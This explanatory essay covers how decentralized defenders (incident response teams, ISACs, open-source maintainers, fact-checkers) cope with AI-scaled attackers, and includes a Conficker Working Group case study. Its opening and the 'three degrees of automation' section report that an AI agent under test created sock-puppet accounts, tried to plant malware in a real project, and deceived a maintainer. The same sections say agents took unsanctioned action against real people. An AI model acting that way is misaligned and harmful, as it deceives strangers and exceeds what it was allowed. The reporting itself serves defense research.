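# How decentralized groups defend against adversaries who use AI at scale

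## Who defends without a central command, and what AI changes for the attacker

Decentralized defense is protection by independent people or organizations who coordinate without anyone who can give them all orders. In late July 2026, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, warned the owner of a small network-scanning program that a stranger's contribution to it contained malware. Two other accounts insisted that he was wrong, but the owner rejected the contribution. Reuters (2026) reported that Demir learned only afterwards that an AI agent had created both accounts and the malware, and that a British government laboratory had been testing the agent. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or online accounts.

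Nobody had assigned Demir to guard the program, and he had no power to change it. He faced an automated adversary, an attacker who uses software to do most of the work. Much of the world's defense against hacking and disinformation relies on groups that nobody commands, so societal resilience (a society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them) depends partly on whether people in his position can keep up with such attackers.

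### The groups and their powers

Incident response teams are the oldest of these groups. They handle computer security incidents for an organization, a sector or a country, and usually call themselves CERTs or CSIRTs. *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers* (Skierka, Morgus et al., 2015) traces them to November 2, 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris released the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that paralyzed computers across the United States. When Morris saw the damage, he anonymously sent out instructions for killing the worm, but they came too late, and the people running the affected machines had no good way to share protective measures. Within 15 days, Carnegie Mellon University had set up a coordination center to fill that gap, under contract to DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department.

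The early teams could only issue alerts and recommendations. Many later gained authority to act on their own organization's network without asking management first, but teams still rely on persuasion outside that network and sometimes inside it. UniMS-CERT, the team at the University of Münster in Germany, aims to cooperate with the university's administrators and users, and appeals to the IT center when necessary.

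Cooperation between teams depends heavily on personal relationships. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), which draws on interviews and surveys with national teams from twelve countries, found that these are usually the first channel between teams in the same country. It also found a lack of trust worldwide. Teams withhold information because they fear for their reputation, they compete for the same funds, or the other team is too close to the military. Across borders, a working relationship can end when one person changes jobs. National teams exist in 96 percent of countries in Europe, but only 59 percent in Africa and 43 percent in Oceania.

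The teams meet globally through FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which eleven teams founded in 1990. A new team needs nominations from two existing members, a site visit and a two-thirds vote of the steering committee, so membership shows that other professionals have reviewed the team. FIRST can revoke membership if a team fails to cooperate, which seems to be about its strongest sanction. It had 320 member teams in March 2015 and, according to SecurityBrief UK, more than 837 across 115 countries by 2026.

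Each Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) serves the owners and operators of infrastructure in one industry, such as banks or power companies. ISACs are typically nonprofits, and the National Council of ISACs, which links 28 of them, describes them as member-driven bodies that collect, analyze and share threat information. They began with a 1998 US presidential directive, which led the government to ask each critical sector to set one up. *Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs)* describes similar centers in the European Union, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps create and run. An ISAC can warn a whole industry quickly, but each member then has to repair or shield its own systems.

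Much of the information that response teams and ISACs exchange consists of indicators, which are traces that identify an attack, such as a web address, a sender or the fingerprint of a malicious file. When one bank shares an indicator, every other bank that receives it can block the same attack without discovering it again.

Open-source maintainers defend software whose code anyone may read, copy and propose to change. A maintainer, who is often unpaid, accepts or rejects these proposed changes, called pull requests. The Open Source Initiative's *Maintainer Month 2026* (2026) points out that many projects that modern infrastructure depends on have only one maintainer or a small team. Maintainers have almost complete control within their project but none outside it. Only the hosting site, usually GitHub, can suspend an attacker's account. Once a malicious version reaches a package registry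 (a public store, such as npm or PyPI, from which developers' machines download components automatically), the registry's administrators have to stop it from spreading.

Defenders have even less direct power against disinformation. Fact-checkers are journalists and researchers who investigate public claims, and many belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, which holds members to a shared code of principles. They can publish a correction, but only the platform that carries a false post can label or remove it. Rating crowds consist of ordinary users, such as the participants in X's Community Notes, who write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The crowd can add context this way, but it can't delete the post, suspend its author or change the formula that counts the ratings.

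Mutual-aid help desks assist journalists, activists and small nonprofits that have no security staff. Their specialists can examine a suspicious message or secure an account, but they need funding, and they need the platform's help to recover a stolen account. The Threat Intel Coalition, one of FIRST's volunteer groups, does related work for civil society. FIRST reports that the group's activity comes in "busts and booms" as members find time to donate, and that the group has applied for a grant to hire dedicated staff.

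### Notice, verify, tell, act

To stop an attack such as a fake bank website, defenders have to notice it, verify it, tell the right people and act.

A customer notices that a text message links to a login page with a slightly wrong address. Someone then has to verify that the page is a fraud, perhaps by asking the bank or opening the page on an isolated computer, because a mistake could take a legitimate business offline. The address then has to reach people who can use it, such as the bank, browser makers and other defenders. Finally, someone has to remove the page or block access to it. Neither the customer nor the bank can remove the page, but the company that hosts it can, and the registrar that sold the domain name can suspend the name.

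So the last step is usually a request. For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (2016), Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 people who had together helped remove about 1.3 million websites. Court orders were available, but the usual method was to send the provider a notice, and these notices were "requests, not demands." Specialist companies accounted for about 78 percent of the removals and British police for 0.23 percent, though the split is rough because organizations count removals differently. The companies were fast largely because they knew how each provider preferred to be contacted. One wanted a support ticket, another an encrypted list of addresses, and a third a phone call in Mandarin. One interviewee from a takedown company estimated that about 80 percent of fake login pages were on legitimate websites that criminals had broken into, so the person who receives the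 request is often another victim and may not know how to fix the problem.

Different people may carry out each step, and each handover takes time. When attackers uploaded poisoned versions of the popular Python component litellm in 2026, PyPI (2026) measured 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first user report and another 1 hour 12 minutes until the registry quarantined the component. Faster noticing alone could have cut the delay by at most about half.

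Verification also takes time, so a defender who waits for certainty acts late. Quarantine partly solves this by letting a registry block downloads of a suspect project while administrators investigate. Because they can lift the block if the report turns out to be wrong, they need less proof to impose it than they would for a permanent action.

### What AI changes for an attacker

AI lowers the cost of attempting an attack. In a DARPA contest in August 2025, seven automated systems found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code within four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. The contestants were building tools for defense, but an attacker can run the same kind of search. CERT-EU, the response team for the European Union's institutions, also estimates that each new generation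 of models has cut the cost of equivalent analysis roughly tenfold.

When attempts take little money or effort, an attacker can tolerate a low success rate by making many of them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent over a thousand attempts and about 99 percent over five thousand.

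That sum holds only if the attempts are independent. A thousand identical phishing messages are not, because one shared indicator can block them all, so variation matters as much as volume. Changing a single byte of a file changes its standard fingerprint, and virus writers have automated such small changes for decades. A language model can also rewrite the message, the cover story and the structure of the code for each target, which leaves defenders with fewer common traces to share. They then have to recognize behavior instead of checking against a list, which takes more judgment per case.

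Attackers' increased speed is harder to attribute to AI. CERT-EU quotes a Google estimate that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days, meaning attackers now typically strike about a week before a patch is available. Large organizations commonly take 30 to 60 days to install patches. The drop is evidence that attackers have become faster, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. State-backed groups were running large programs to find secret flaws long before language models could help. CERT-EU believes AI mainly lets other attackers work at that pace.

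An attacker who wanted a maintainer's trust used to have to write plausible messages for weeks, perhaps under several names. An agent can now produce a sock puppet (a false identity that makes one party look like several) in the middle of an argument, complete with a profession and technical opinions. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him second-guess whether he was accusing someone wrongly. This kind of attack targets the verify step and works particularly well on conscientious people.

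Agents also persist with difficult targets. The one Demir encountered spent 34 hours on its attempt, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Many human criminals would have moved on to an easier target. Defenders have long benefited, probably more than they realize, from attackers giving up.

Defenders can use the same models, and CERT-EU urges them to, but the work still falls more heavily on them. An attacker needs one working method and can discard the failures, while a defender has to check every finding and repair each flaw without breaking something else. Maintainers already feel this strain from well-meaning contributors. In a survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026), they listed a potential flood of low-effort AI-written pull requests among their main worries. Yet most put AI-generated contributions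 through the same review as any other, so the same reviewers have to handle the added volume.

### Three degrees of automation

People often speak of "AI attacks" as one thing, but the evidence comes from three quite different situations.

Simple automation is software that repeats fixed instructions. The Morris worm needed no AI, and neither does most bulk abuse today. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* counted 394,877 new malicious packages in the last three months of 2025, more than in the rest of the year combined, and attributed the jump largely to a single, highly automated campaign. The figure shows how much volume one campaign can generate, but it is not evidence that AI agents were involved.

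In an AI-assisted attack, people choose the targets and make the decisions, and a model does part of the work. CERT-EU gives the example of FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical skill that briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware gang. Analysts at the security firm Check Point concluded that AI had generated much of its tooling. The case supports the claim that AI increases the number of capable attackers. Ella Hamwaka of Malawi's national response team similarly complained in SecurityBrief US's *Top cybersecurity shifts FIRST experts say will define 2026* (2025) that even unskilled attackers had the same access to AI tools as professional testers. But FunkSec still depended on its members, who had to be awake, agree on a plan and avoid arrest.

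In an attack run by an AI agent, the model itself picks the next step and adapts when something fails. For example, *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 test runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but the testers had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left internet access open, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no legitimate solution. The report shows that an agent can sustain a campaign of deception against strangers, though, as AISI acknowledges, it can't establish how often this happens elsewhere.

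The three are hard to tell apart from outside. Demir thought he was dealing with a human because his opponent lied to him. AISI knew otherwise only because it had the agent's records, which the target of an ordinary attack would not have. So claims about how far AI drove an attack tend to rest on what the attacker left behind or on what the company that supplied the model can see.

### Decentralized by degree

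Few of these groups are fully decentralized. Most national response teams are government bodies, which may have considerable authority at home but have none over their counterparts abroad. The first coordination center and the ISACs both began with government funding or at a government's request. FIRST has a board and bylaws, but its members can overrule the leadership, as in June 2026, when a proposal for a smaller board with longer terms fell short of the required two-thirds majority.

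It is more useful to ask which of the four steps depends on a single person or organization. Noticing is usually the most dispersed step, since any user may see something odd, while acting is usually the most concentrated. Thousands of strangers may inspect Python packages, but PyPI's few administrators decide whether a suspicious one stays available. Crowd rating works only while the platform keeps the program running, and a help desk may last only as long as its grant.

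Concentration at that step has a large advantage because one decision protects everyone at once. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within a day (PyPI, 2025). But concentration also makes every other defender depend on whoever is on duty. In figures released a year earlier, the slowest removal came a little over four days after the report, during the July 4 holiday weekend (PyPI, 2024).

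## Why voluntary defense is strong at some tasks and weak at others

When PyPI's administrators quarantine a malicious package, they protect everyone who might have downloaded it, including people who have never reported anything. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because it is hard to exclude people who didn't help, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for anyone else. Public goods encourage free riding, or enjoying the benefit while leaving the work to others.

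### Free riding

Suppose ten banks share indicators. Analyzing an attack well enough to warn the others takes a bank 1 unit of effort, and the warning is worth 0.3 units to each of the ten, including the bank that wrote it. The group gains 3 units in total, but that bank puts in 1 and gets back only 0.3, so it loses 0.7.

If all ten banks contribute, each gets 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2. A bank that stops while the other nine keep contributing gets 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. Each bank does better by stopping, whatever the others do, but if they all reason this way, they all get nothing.

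This result depends on each bank gaining only 0.3 from its own analysis. A bank large enough to gain 1.2 would do the work anyway. The economist Hal Varian showed in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that when members' efforts add up, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest do none. The total is still too small, because that member ignores what its work is worth to everyone else.

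In practice, people free ride much less than this reasoning predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) suggested in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that this is partly because the amount of a public good often isn't the sum of individual contributions.

### One success or no failures

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two alternatives to adding up everyone's contributions, and Varian later explained all three cases with a city wall. In a total-effort task, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. In a weakest-link task, the wall is only as good as its lowest stretch, so one member's failure exposes everyone. In a best-shot task, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so one member's success is enough.

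Guarding a shared network is a weakest-link task. Suppose a hundred members each keep intruders out with probability 0.99, and one breach exposes them all. The probability that all hundred succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, each member could fail only about once in 950 attacks.

Noticing an attack is a best-shot task, meaning the group succeeds if any one member does. If a hundred people watch for an attack and each independently has only a 5 percent chance of noticing it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If half of them left, the group would still miss only about 8 percent of attacks.

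This is the main reason to expect decentralized groups to be good at noticing. Verification is also partly a best-shot task, since one sound analysis can be enough, but only if other people can tell it from an unsound one. Acting is sometimes a best-shot task, as when a hosting company removes a fake bank page for everyone at once, and sometimes a weakest-link task, as when every machine on a shared network must be patched.

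Oddly, the temptation to free ride is stronger in best-shot tasks than in weakest-link tasks. In a best-shot task, extra effort is wasted once somebody has succeeded, so everyone would like to leave the work to someone else. In a weakest-link task, a member who slacks off reduces its own protection along with everyone else's. In their experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the most free riding in best-shot tasks and the least in weakest-link tasks.

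Weakest-link tasks are often difficult because some members can't afford to do better. In Varian's model, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of the whole system. On a real network, that member might be a small clinic with no security staff. Urging the other members to work harder achieves nothing. Adding members tends to lower reliability, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive. Richer members would do more good by paying for the clinic's protection.

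Free riding can also erode the advantage of having many watchers. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argued that extra backups can make a system less reliable because people come to rely on one another. If each of the hundred watchers assumes that someone else is looking, and each one's chance of noticing an attack falls from 0.05 to 0.005, together they catch about 39 percent of attacks, slightly fewer than the 40 percent that ten diligent watchers would catch.

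Attackers often have a best-shot task, since one way in is enough. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest between weakest-link defenders and best-shot attackers, and finds that attackers free ride too. The attacker who most wants the prize may leave all the work to a partner who wants it less. A person who runs a thousand AI agents doesn't have this problem, because that person pays for all the agents and keeps all the gain.

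Varian also considered a single defender and a single attacker, where the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. Suppose a unit of effort costs each of them 1, the defender values safety at 10 and the attacker values success at 5. The defender's ratio of cost to benefit is 0.1 and the attacker's is 0.2, so the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter further attacks. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to 0.25, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.05, and the attacks continue even though the defender has to work at full capacity. The model is crude, but it suggests that lower attack costs could force defenders who once needed only occasional vigilance to work at full effort permanently, which volunteers are badly placed to do.

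### When every watcher uses the same tool

The 0.6 percent figure holds only if the watchers make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that all hundred run the same AI tool and trust its answer. If the tool has a 5 percent chance of noticing the attack, they all notice it or all miss it, and the miss rate is 95 percent, the same as for one watcher. Even with a much better tool that cannot detect three attacks in ten, the miss rate can't fall below 30 percent, however many people rely on it.

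Each watcher may still have good reason to choose that tool. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it, yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would, because its users make the same mistakes.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much copies of one model overlap. They had ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70. For *N* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ*, the effective number of independent forecasters is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*). Ten copies therefore counted for about 1.4 forecasters, and more copies barely help, since the formula can never exceed 1/*ρ*.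 The ten-copy market chose correctly 67.6 percent of the time, against 70.2 percent for a single copy. Mixing two model families raised the effective number to a little over 2. (The formula is about pooled forecasts, so it doesn't translate directly into the chance that at least one watcher notices an attack.)

Buying AI models from different companies may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even across companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from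 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These results come from quizzes and forecasts, mostly with models that newer ones have surpassed, so the exact figures may not apply to spotting attacks.

Combining different kinds of tool looks more promising. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 108 known flaws in 20 web applications. A conventional scanner that applies fixed rules found 89, an AI reviewer running Claude Opus 5 found 85, and together they found 101. Five other comparable setups, all using AI, found no others. If the two tools had missed flaws independently, both would have missed about 4. They both missed 7, so the flaws they missed overlapped only somewhat. The researchers all work for Snyk, which sells the conventional scanner, and the result suits their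 employer.

Tal and colleagues also traced some of the AI reviewer's misses to its built-in instructions, which exclude one class of flaw and allow it to report two others only at extremely high confidence. The reviewer found 9 of the 20 flaws in those classes, while the same model with a different prompt found 16. Everyone who runs the default command has the same gap, however carefully they read the results.

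A volunteer group can create such a bottleneck without a language model. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat et al., 2022) tracked the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had over 4,000 members but mostly aggregated threat information that the security industry already published. The coalition ran reports through one automated check. The study found that this check kept false alarms low but also threw out many of the members' own discoveries.

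### Why protection is worth less among exposed neighbors

In some shared systems, a member's reason to invest depends on what the others do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with two airlines that transfer bags to each other, using illustrative numbers. Screening costs an airline 185. An airline that doesn't screen its own bags has a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of them. An airline whose partner doesn't screen has a 10 percent chance of receiving a bomb from that partner.

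If the partner screens, screening saves the airline an expected loss of 200 and costs 185, so the airline buys it. If the partner doesn't, a transferred bag may destroy the plane anyway, so screening is worth only 0.9 × 200 = 180, and the airline won't buy it. The situation is therefore stable when both screen and when neither does. Each airline pays 185 if both screen and faces an expected loss of 280 if neither does, so both would prefer that they both screen, but neither gains by starting alone.

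The effect is stronger on a computer network because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same numbers, protection is worth 200 × 0.9^*k* to a member with *k* exposed neighbors, which is about 77 with nine exposed neighbors and about 1 with forty-nine. The value is so low with forty-nine because those neighbors will almost certainly infect the machine whatever its owner does.

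A few members buying protection together can reverse this. In a group of ten where protection costs 100, it is worth only 77 to each member while nobody has it, so nobody buys it. If three members agree to buy it together, each of the other seven has only six exposed neighbors. Protection is now worth 106 to them, so they buy it too. Until they do, protection is worth about 96 to each of the first three, so a funder could cover their loss with 5 apiece.

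*Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) showed that such tipping can happen when each member gains more from protection as others adopt it. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) added that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest. An association could organize that group. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' association require screening and that members refuse bags from airlines that don't comply.

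In the example, though, all members face the same costs and know the odds, which is rare in real networks. A member whose costs exceed 200 will never join, however many others do, and on a weakest-link network that member keeps everyone exposed. Participation also doesn't tip this way when the task is noticing attacks. That task is closer to Kunreuther and Heal's example of vaccination, where each person gains less from the vaccine as more neighbors get it. A fiftieth watcher adds little to the first forty-nine, so early joiners may discourage later ones.

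### How a cheap sender overloads a careful checker

Working through a queue of reports is a total-effort task. Suppose a software project receives ten reports a day, each takes two hours to check, and the maintainers can work a combined 16 hours a day. They check eight reports a day and leave two unread, so after 30 days, 60 reports are waiting. Clearing them would take more than a week even if no new ones arrived.

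Sending a report takes almost no effort. Someone who generates ten reports at one minute each spends ten minutes and creates twenty hours of work for other people, and the reports only have to look plausible until somebody has checked them. An adversary can do this on purpose, as Operation Overload did to fact-checkers, but well-meaning senders create the same backlog.

Weak reports also make the good ones take longer to find. If the share of genuine reports falls from one in six to one in twenty, the time needed to find one real flaw rises from 12 hours to 40. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly that drop in the genuine share at the file-transfer tool curl.

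Afroz and colleagues looked for signs of overload in 294 open-source projects with more than 2 million pull requests and issues. The number of pull requests rose in 2025 while the share that maintainers accepted fell. For one-time contributors, the acceptance rate was 18 percent below what earlier trends predicted. The researchers chose 2025 as the dividing line because AI-assisted contribution became routine that year, but anything else that changed at the same time would also affect the figure.

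In the example, the maintainers could keep up by reducing arrivals to eight a day, cutting the checking time to 96 minutes, or finding another four hours of labor.

A project can reduce the number of reports it receives by requiring a deposit, a track record or a working demonstration of the flaw. It can also stop paying rewards, which some maintainers in *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) blame for attracting reports in bad faith. Many projects try rules instead. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that 51 percent of the AI contribution policies in one set required people to disclose their use of AI, and 74 percent required human involvement, but a dishonest sender can lie about both. Stricter barriers also keep out newcomers, and Afroz and colleagues warn that a project then loses the people who would later have shared the reviewing.

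AI can reduce the work of checking by triaging reports, which means sorting those that need action from those that don't. *You can contribute if you* (2026) supports this as long as a human remains accountable for the decision. The drawback is again the shared blind spot. If many projects use the same triage tool and it discards a genuine report, sending it to another of those projects won't help.

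Projects can also share the checking through a clearing house, a body that collects reports of software flaws, removes duplicates and arranges fixes. One check then serves many projects. However, the clearing house is a public good that each project would prefer the others to staff. It also lets more people read about unfixed flaws, which makes a leak more likely.

Extra labor alone can't keep up with a sender who can multiply the number of reports overnight. At 100 reports a day, the original maintainers would have less than ten minutes for each, and giving each report the full two hours would take 25 people working eight-hour days. So any lasting solution probably has to require money or effort from the sender, or make most checks take very little work.

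### Ostrom's conditions for lasting self-governance

A maintainer can't spend the same hour on two reports. In this respect, reviewing time resembles fish or irrigation water, which economists call common-pool resources because people can use them up and it is hard to keep anyone out. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, collected cases from around the world in which users had managed such resources themselves for a long time. The standard view had been that users would ruin them unless a government or private owner took control.

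Ostrom found no specific rule that explained their success, but the lasting systems shared several broader conditions. They had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource. The users, or people who answered to them, did the monitoring. Penalties were small for a first offense and larger for repeat offenders. Where a resource belonged to a larger system, local groups handled local matters and wider bodies handled matters that crossed between groups. In Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change, improve people’s livelihoods* (2014), Ostrom attributes well-kept resources to users who have a long-term interest in them and invest in monitoring and trust.

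Such an arrangement is polycentric, meaning it has many decision centers that are formally independent but take account of one another. Some tasks can still be done on a larger scale. When Ostrom and colleagues studied American police in the 1970s, they found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods. But metropolitan areas did better when only a few agencies ran services such as crime laboratories and radio communication. The cyber equivalent might be many independent watchers who send difficult samples to a few well-equipped laboratories.

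Ostrom's conditions may not apply to online groups, because they came largely from small, stable communities whose members knew one another. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* includes long-term tenure rights among them. An attacker can abandon an online account the day it is caught, whereas a farmer who takes too much water will still be living beside the same canal next year. If a first offense brings only a warning, someone with a thousand accounts can offend a thousand times and receive only warnings. Attackers can also use fake accounts to volunteer as monitors. The objection is consistent with Ostrom's laboratory experiments, in which people who could talk to one another often kept their agreements, while anonymous participants who couldn't communicate overused the resource.

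A later review of about 100 studies found that two-thirds of them supported Ostrom's conditions. But those studies covered common-pool resources such as forests and irrigation systems, where nobody could create fake participants at almost no cost.

The objection is weaker for incident response teams and ISACs. Because FIRST vets new teams, its members know roughly whom they are dealing with, though it has few obvious penalties short of expulsion. Open-source projects and rating crowds are much more exposed because almost anyone can join. They can require a sponsor or a record of past work before trusting someone, but an attacker can use an AI agent to build that record over time, and an honest newcomer may not bother to meet the requirement.

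## The Conficker Working Group: a coalition against an automated worm, 2008 to 2010

In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began spreading among Windows computers, and eventually infected millions of them. The volunteers, companies and domain registries who opposed it performed a weakest-link task, in which one failure can undo everyone's work, every day for more than a year. Their effort makes a good baseline because it took place long before AI agents existed. Members also described their mistakes frankly in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a "lessons learned" report that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

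Four weeks before Conficker appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the worm exploited. But one security firm estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The number of computers probing sensors at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, rose overnight from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000.

### Both sides compute the same list

A botnet is a group of infected computers that take orders from one controller. Earlier botnets usually fetched their orders from a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders learned to block. Conficker instead used a formula to generate new addresses every day.

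In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran took the worm's program apart and reconstructed its formula for generating domain names. The worm got the date from a popular website such as Google or Yahoo and fed it into a random number generator. The generator always gave the same output for the same date, so every infected computer generated the same 250 names, with endings such as .com or .org. Every three hours, the computer tried the names. If one led to a server that offered a file, the computer downloaded the file and ran it, provided the worm's creators had digitally signed it.

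The worm's authors could run the same formula, register one of the 250 names and wait for infected computers to connect. But anyone else with the formula could work out the names for future dates. Defenders could have those names blocked, or register them first and point them to a sinkhole, a server that records which computers connect to it. This let them count the infected computers, but because of the signature they couldn't use the worm's own update channel to send a removal tool.

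Reading the worm's code was a best-shot task, since one success was enough for everyone. SRI published its analysis on February 4, 2009, and the defenders used it although nobody from SRI had yet joined them. Blocking the domain names the worm generated left much less room for error. The second variant, released in December 2008, added its own 250 names a day, bringing the total to 500 a day, or 15,000 a month. If each name had the same independent chance of being missed, a 90 percent chance of blocking every name for a month would require missing no more than about one in 142,000.

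### Who joined and who could act

A similar defense had just failed. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the domain names that another botnet, Srizbi, was going to use. This kept the criminals from regaining control of the botnet for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford to register more names.

*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that Support Intelligence, a security firm and one of the first to block Conficker, was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. On January 28, 2009, one of its researchers asked for financial relief from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system and employed Piscitello. On February 3, researchers, registry operators, ICANN staff and an FBI representative met at a conference in Atlanta and agreed that researchers would generate the daily lists of names and registries would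 block them. ICANN waived its fees and approached registries abroad.

A domain registry runs one or more top-level domains, the endings of web addresses, and can stop anyone from registering a name there. The registries Verisign, Neustar and Afilias managed all five endings that the original worm used, so a handful of people could authorize most of the blocking. The second variant added three endings, including China's .cn. The Chinese authorities quickly agreed to cooperate, and according to some analysts they seized names that already had owners without checking who owned them. Elsewhere, members investigated such names individually. One name on the list for March 13 belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to a sinkhole so that millions of infected computers wouldn't overwhelm the airline's website.

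People generally had to know a member to join the group. Many of the core members had worked together before, and one thought that 80 to 90 percent of the same names would appear on the lists of similar efforts. These ties helped members trust one another quickly, but relying on them left out useful people. One researcher who joined more than a month late told The Rendon Group that "nobody invited us."

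The group had to grow because it needed registries and internet providers that nobody in it knew. By late March its mailing list had at least 300 people, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into subgroups with separate lists and vetted people again. About a dozen core members made the main decisions by consensus. They had no way to compel anyone, and one member said that volunteers would have quit if they had tried.

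Governments mostly watched. The US government funded SRI's research, which proved important, but its response team, US-CERT, joined the mailing list only in mid-March. Police agencies from several countries also followed the lists. Members complained that they gave the government information and rarely got any back, and one described the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge." Members disagreed about whether the government should have done more. Several thought that American leadership would have politicized the requests to other countries, and China's quick agreement gives that view some support.

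### From 250 names to 50,000

Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group publicly on February 12 and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's creators. By then the group had registered every domain name the worm would use to look for updates over the next ten days. Four days later, a new variant appeared that could receive updates without using the domain names.

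The next version, which most of the group called Conficker C and Microsoft called D, began spreading in early March. From April 1 it would generate 50,000 domain names a day. That figure and the original 250 are the limits of the name-generating loops in the worm's code. The names covered 110 top-level domains, though some accounts say 116. The code listing in *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) shows that the worm chose among 116 endings, but some pairs, such as .ag and .com.ag, belong to the same top-level domain. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) also gives 110.

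The worm's creators needed little more than a larger number and a longer list of domain endings for this part of the rewrite. The defenders had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 registries to help, most of which ran the domains of individual countries. SecurityWeek explained that these registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN and followed local law. Some refused to block names without a court order, and even a day's delay could be too long because the list changed daily. ICANN had never tried to reach all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. Symantec considered it practically infeasible to register so many names every day. Yet the vast majority of the registries cooperated, and nothing reached the worm through these domains on April 1.

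A missed name on the longer list was also less dangerous than one on the older lists, which could reach every online machine running that variant. Each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, chosen at random, so a single missed name would have reached only about 1 percent of the machines that day. To reach half of them, the worm's authors would have needed about 70 unblocked names.

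The damaging mistakes involved the older lists. On March 10 and 17, members failed to register names they should have blocked, and the worm's authors used the gaps to upgrade more machines to the new version, Conficker C. The Rendon Group counts two missed names in one passage and three in another. The higher count may be right, since Porras and colleagues dated the first upgrades to March 4 or 5. Members missed the names mainly through human error, such as mistakes in generating the lists, and they often did this work on top of full-time jobs. Nearly a million computers moved to Conficker C.

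Those computers could pass signed files directly to one another, so blocking domain names no longer cut them off. Some members already suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to exhaust them and that this peer-to-peer channel was the real threat. Around April 8, Conficker's authors used the channel to install a program for sending spam and fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake software. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with the scheme.

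### Cut off but still infected

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group for its report. All but one considered the working group at least a qualified success at slowing the worm and keeping its author from using the botnet for a major attack. They were judging their own work, and nobody knows whether the author planned such an attack. The Rendon Group also noted that the author didn't seem to try very hard. Still, the working group kept the author from reaching most of the infected computers, and after April 2009 it saw no further attempt to update or instruct any of them.

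Cleaning the infected computers went badly, and one member called it an "absolute failure." A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million machines still carried the two older variants. Asghari and colleagues later examined nearly six years of sinkhole records and found that almost a million machines remained infected in 2014. In the median country, infections fell by 37 percent a year. Countries with national centers for cleaning up botnets did no better than the rest.

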